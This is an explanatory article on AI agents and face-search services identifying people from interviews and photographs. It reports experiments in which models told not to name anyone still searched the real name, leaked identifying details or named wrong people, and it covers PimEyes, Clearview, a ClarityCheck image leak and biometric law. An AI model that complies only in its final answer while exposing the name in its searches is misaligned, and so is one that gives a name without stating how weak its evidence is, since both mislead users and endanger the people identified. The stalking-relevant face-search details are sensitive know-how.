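Wen and Li then added an instruction not to identify anyone. They tested 12 setups, 11 of them with search, on 143 interviews. At least one setup had solved each interview before, which is why the starting figures are so high. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models gave the right name.

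| Model | No privacy instruction | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 50.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7 | 47.6 |
| Average of all 12 setups | 75.1 | 21.6 |

The instruction worked perfectly for two of these models and not at all for Llama 4 Maverick. Even so, in 37% of the answers that named nobody, the person's name had appeared in the agent's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name under the instruction but retrieved it for 62% of the interviews, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one run, an agent used the person's real name in two of its eight searches, received eight pages that named them, and then returned an empty answer.

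A withheld name can also be easy to recover. In 58% of the answers that named nobody, the agent described the person in some detail. One answer gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. Those details would be enough for anyone with a search engine to find the name.

These results may not carry over to photographs. The agents pieced together biographical clues, which many photographs lack. But a single reverse image search might return a captioned copy of the picture, in which case the agent wouldn't need those clues. Developers have also trained some models specifically to refuse to name people in pictures, and this training may work more reliably than an instruction added afterwards.

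But whatever the type of input, telling an agent to leave a person's name out of its answer still leaves the name in its trajectory, where it can guide further searches. A product that displays those searches could also show the name to the user. Developers could prevent some of this by using software to remove names from search results before the model reads them, but that would also remove the names of photographers and public figures that a fact-checker needs.

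### Search engines for faces

Someone who wants to identify a stranger can use a face search engine instead of persuading a chatbot to do it. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* advertises a search that anyone can use, covering more than 10 billion images and returning results in under five seconds. The company presents it as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, but also markets it to private investigators. Its most expensive plan allows unlimited daily searches.

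Face search can find people in pictures that nobody has labelled. A reporter for GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* paid about $30 for PimEyes in 2024, and in less than a minute it found the reporter's unlabelled face in a picture from a press conference. Michigan Public (2023) reported that PimEyes can also find people in the background of other people's photographs, such as diners in a restaurant, and that it has been criticised as a tool for stalkers. Even when no name is attached to a picture, the page it appears on can reveal where the person was and whom they were with.

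PimEyes gives its accuracy as 99.5% in one place and 98% in another on the same page, without defining either figure. Neither can mean accuracy per comparison, since a 0.5% error rate across 10 billion faces would produce 50 million false matches for each search:

expected false matches = faces in the index × chance of a false match per comparison

Even if the software confused two strangers only once in 100 million comparisons, a search of 10 billion faces would return about 100 false matches. Ranking can put the right person above them, but if that person isn't in the index, every result will be someone else.

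Clearview AI sells face search to police, government agencies and public defenders, but not directly to the public. Its search seems to reach further than PimEyes's. According to GZERO Media, when Clearview's co-founder searched for Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who has written about both companies, the results included 160 photographs of her.

*This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes InquiryIQ, a Clearview prototype first reported by WIRED. The prototype starts from a possible face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Investigators could already do this by hand, but the time it took limited how many people they could investigate. Clearview calls the prototype an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators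 found their information. The company hasn't released it to police and says a person would have to verify what it finds.

### When the name is wrong

A person checking the results may not notice a mistaken face match. If InquiryIQ started from the wrong person, it could find that person's real employer, address and friends. These details would agree with one another because they all belong to the same stranger, so their agreement wouldn't confirm the match. The checker would need to compare the original photograph with the matched one, and even that might not help if the two people look alike.

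Wrong names were common in Wen and Li's experiments too. The models could propose several names for one interview, and for the six strongest setups with search, only 18% to 45% of the proposed names were right. The models' stated confidence was useful but not fully reliable, since 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence were right.

The privacy instruction didn't solve this problem. Across the 12 setups, 727 of 1,716 answers still named someone. Only about 370 answers were correct, so roughly half of the 727 named only people who had nothing to do with the interview. Wen and Li also found that when the right name was in the search results but the model didn't choose it, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

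An agent can reduce the risk by reporting how it identified the person in a photograph. The user can check a statement like "The newspaper that published this photograph names her in its caption." "She resembles a woman on this website" is much weaker evidence, and an agent that gives only a name based on it hides that weakness from the user.

### Where the user's picture goes

Identification can also expose the person who asks. When an agent runs a reverse image search, the company that operates the model sends the picture to a search engine, sometimes through another company. Each company may have different rules on how long it keeps the picture.

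Anthropic's image guide states that the company doesn't train models on uploaded images and that Claude receives no metadata from them. Those assurances don't apply to an outside search service. ThePrint's June 2026 report on Anthropic's privacy policy notes that once a user connects Claude to another service, Claude can send it the user's inputs, which that service then handles under its own policy. The connection can stay active until the user turns it off. If the tool sends the original file, it might also send coordinates stored in the EXIF data.

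Google may also keep a record of the addresses of online pictures that people search with, according to one of its help pages.

Cropping can limit what an agent reveals to a search engine. If the user only wants to know about a badge on someone's jacket, the agent can upload only the badge and leave out the people and the room they are in. Cropping to a face, however, supplies the image needed to search for that person.

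A leak reported in August 2026 exposed pictures uploaded to ClarityCheck, a people-search service. The service invites users to "identify anyone in a photo", though it says it doesn't use face recognition. It had told users that their searches were "private and secure", but Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, found 9,042,977 of its image files online, totalling 450.2 GB, according to Information Security Buzz. Anyone with the right web address could open them without logging in. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people's faces* (2026) reports that the files included pictures of children and that a second fault exposed email addresses and phone numbers.

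Fewer people were affected than there were files, because the collection included cropped and resized copies. 9to5Mac reports that the files were accessible for several months, while Arntz writes that nobody knows how long they had been exposed before Fowler found them. ClarityCheck argued that the files weren't public, since search engines hadn't indexed their addresses, but Fowler found the addresses in the site's code. He had already warned the company, but it restricted access only after WIRED contacted it in July.

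ClarityCheck also required users to confirm that they had the right to upload each picture. Fowler doubted that the confirmation meant much, because people rarely need a search engine to identify themselves or someone they know. Many of the people in the files may never have known that someone had uploaded their picture.

PimEyes says it never stores uploaded images, but elsewhere on the same page it says it never stores them "without your permission". Users of any such service can't easily check whether it stores their images.

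### Which laws apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law, and Britain has its own version. Both treat a name attached to a picture as personal data, however the agent found it. A photograph becomes biometric data, which has stronger protection, only when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify the person. Face recognition is therefore subject to stricter rules than reading a caption or a race number.

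The EU's AI Act adds specific bans. According to OpenAI's guide to them, one is on building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV, which is directly relevant to services that collect faces from the web. The Act also restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, and bans most uses of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. A user who asks an agent about one holiday photograph is doing none of these things.

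The United States had no federal law on face recognition when GZERO Media reviewed the subject in 2024, but Illinois, Texas and Washington had biometric privacy laws. The Illinois law, BIPA, requires companies to get consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* describes claims under BIPA against OpenAI and Prisma Labs, a photo app company. California's general privacy law also covers biometric data.

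Laws on biometrics don't apply to an agent that learns the runner's name from her race number, because it never analyses her face. The GDPR's general rules could still apply to the company that runs the agent. But they exempt purely personal activity, which may include a private user looking up a stranger's name and telling nobody. The user's later actions could break other laws, such as those against stalking and harassment.
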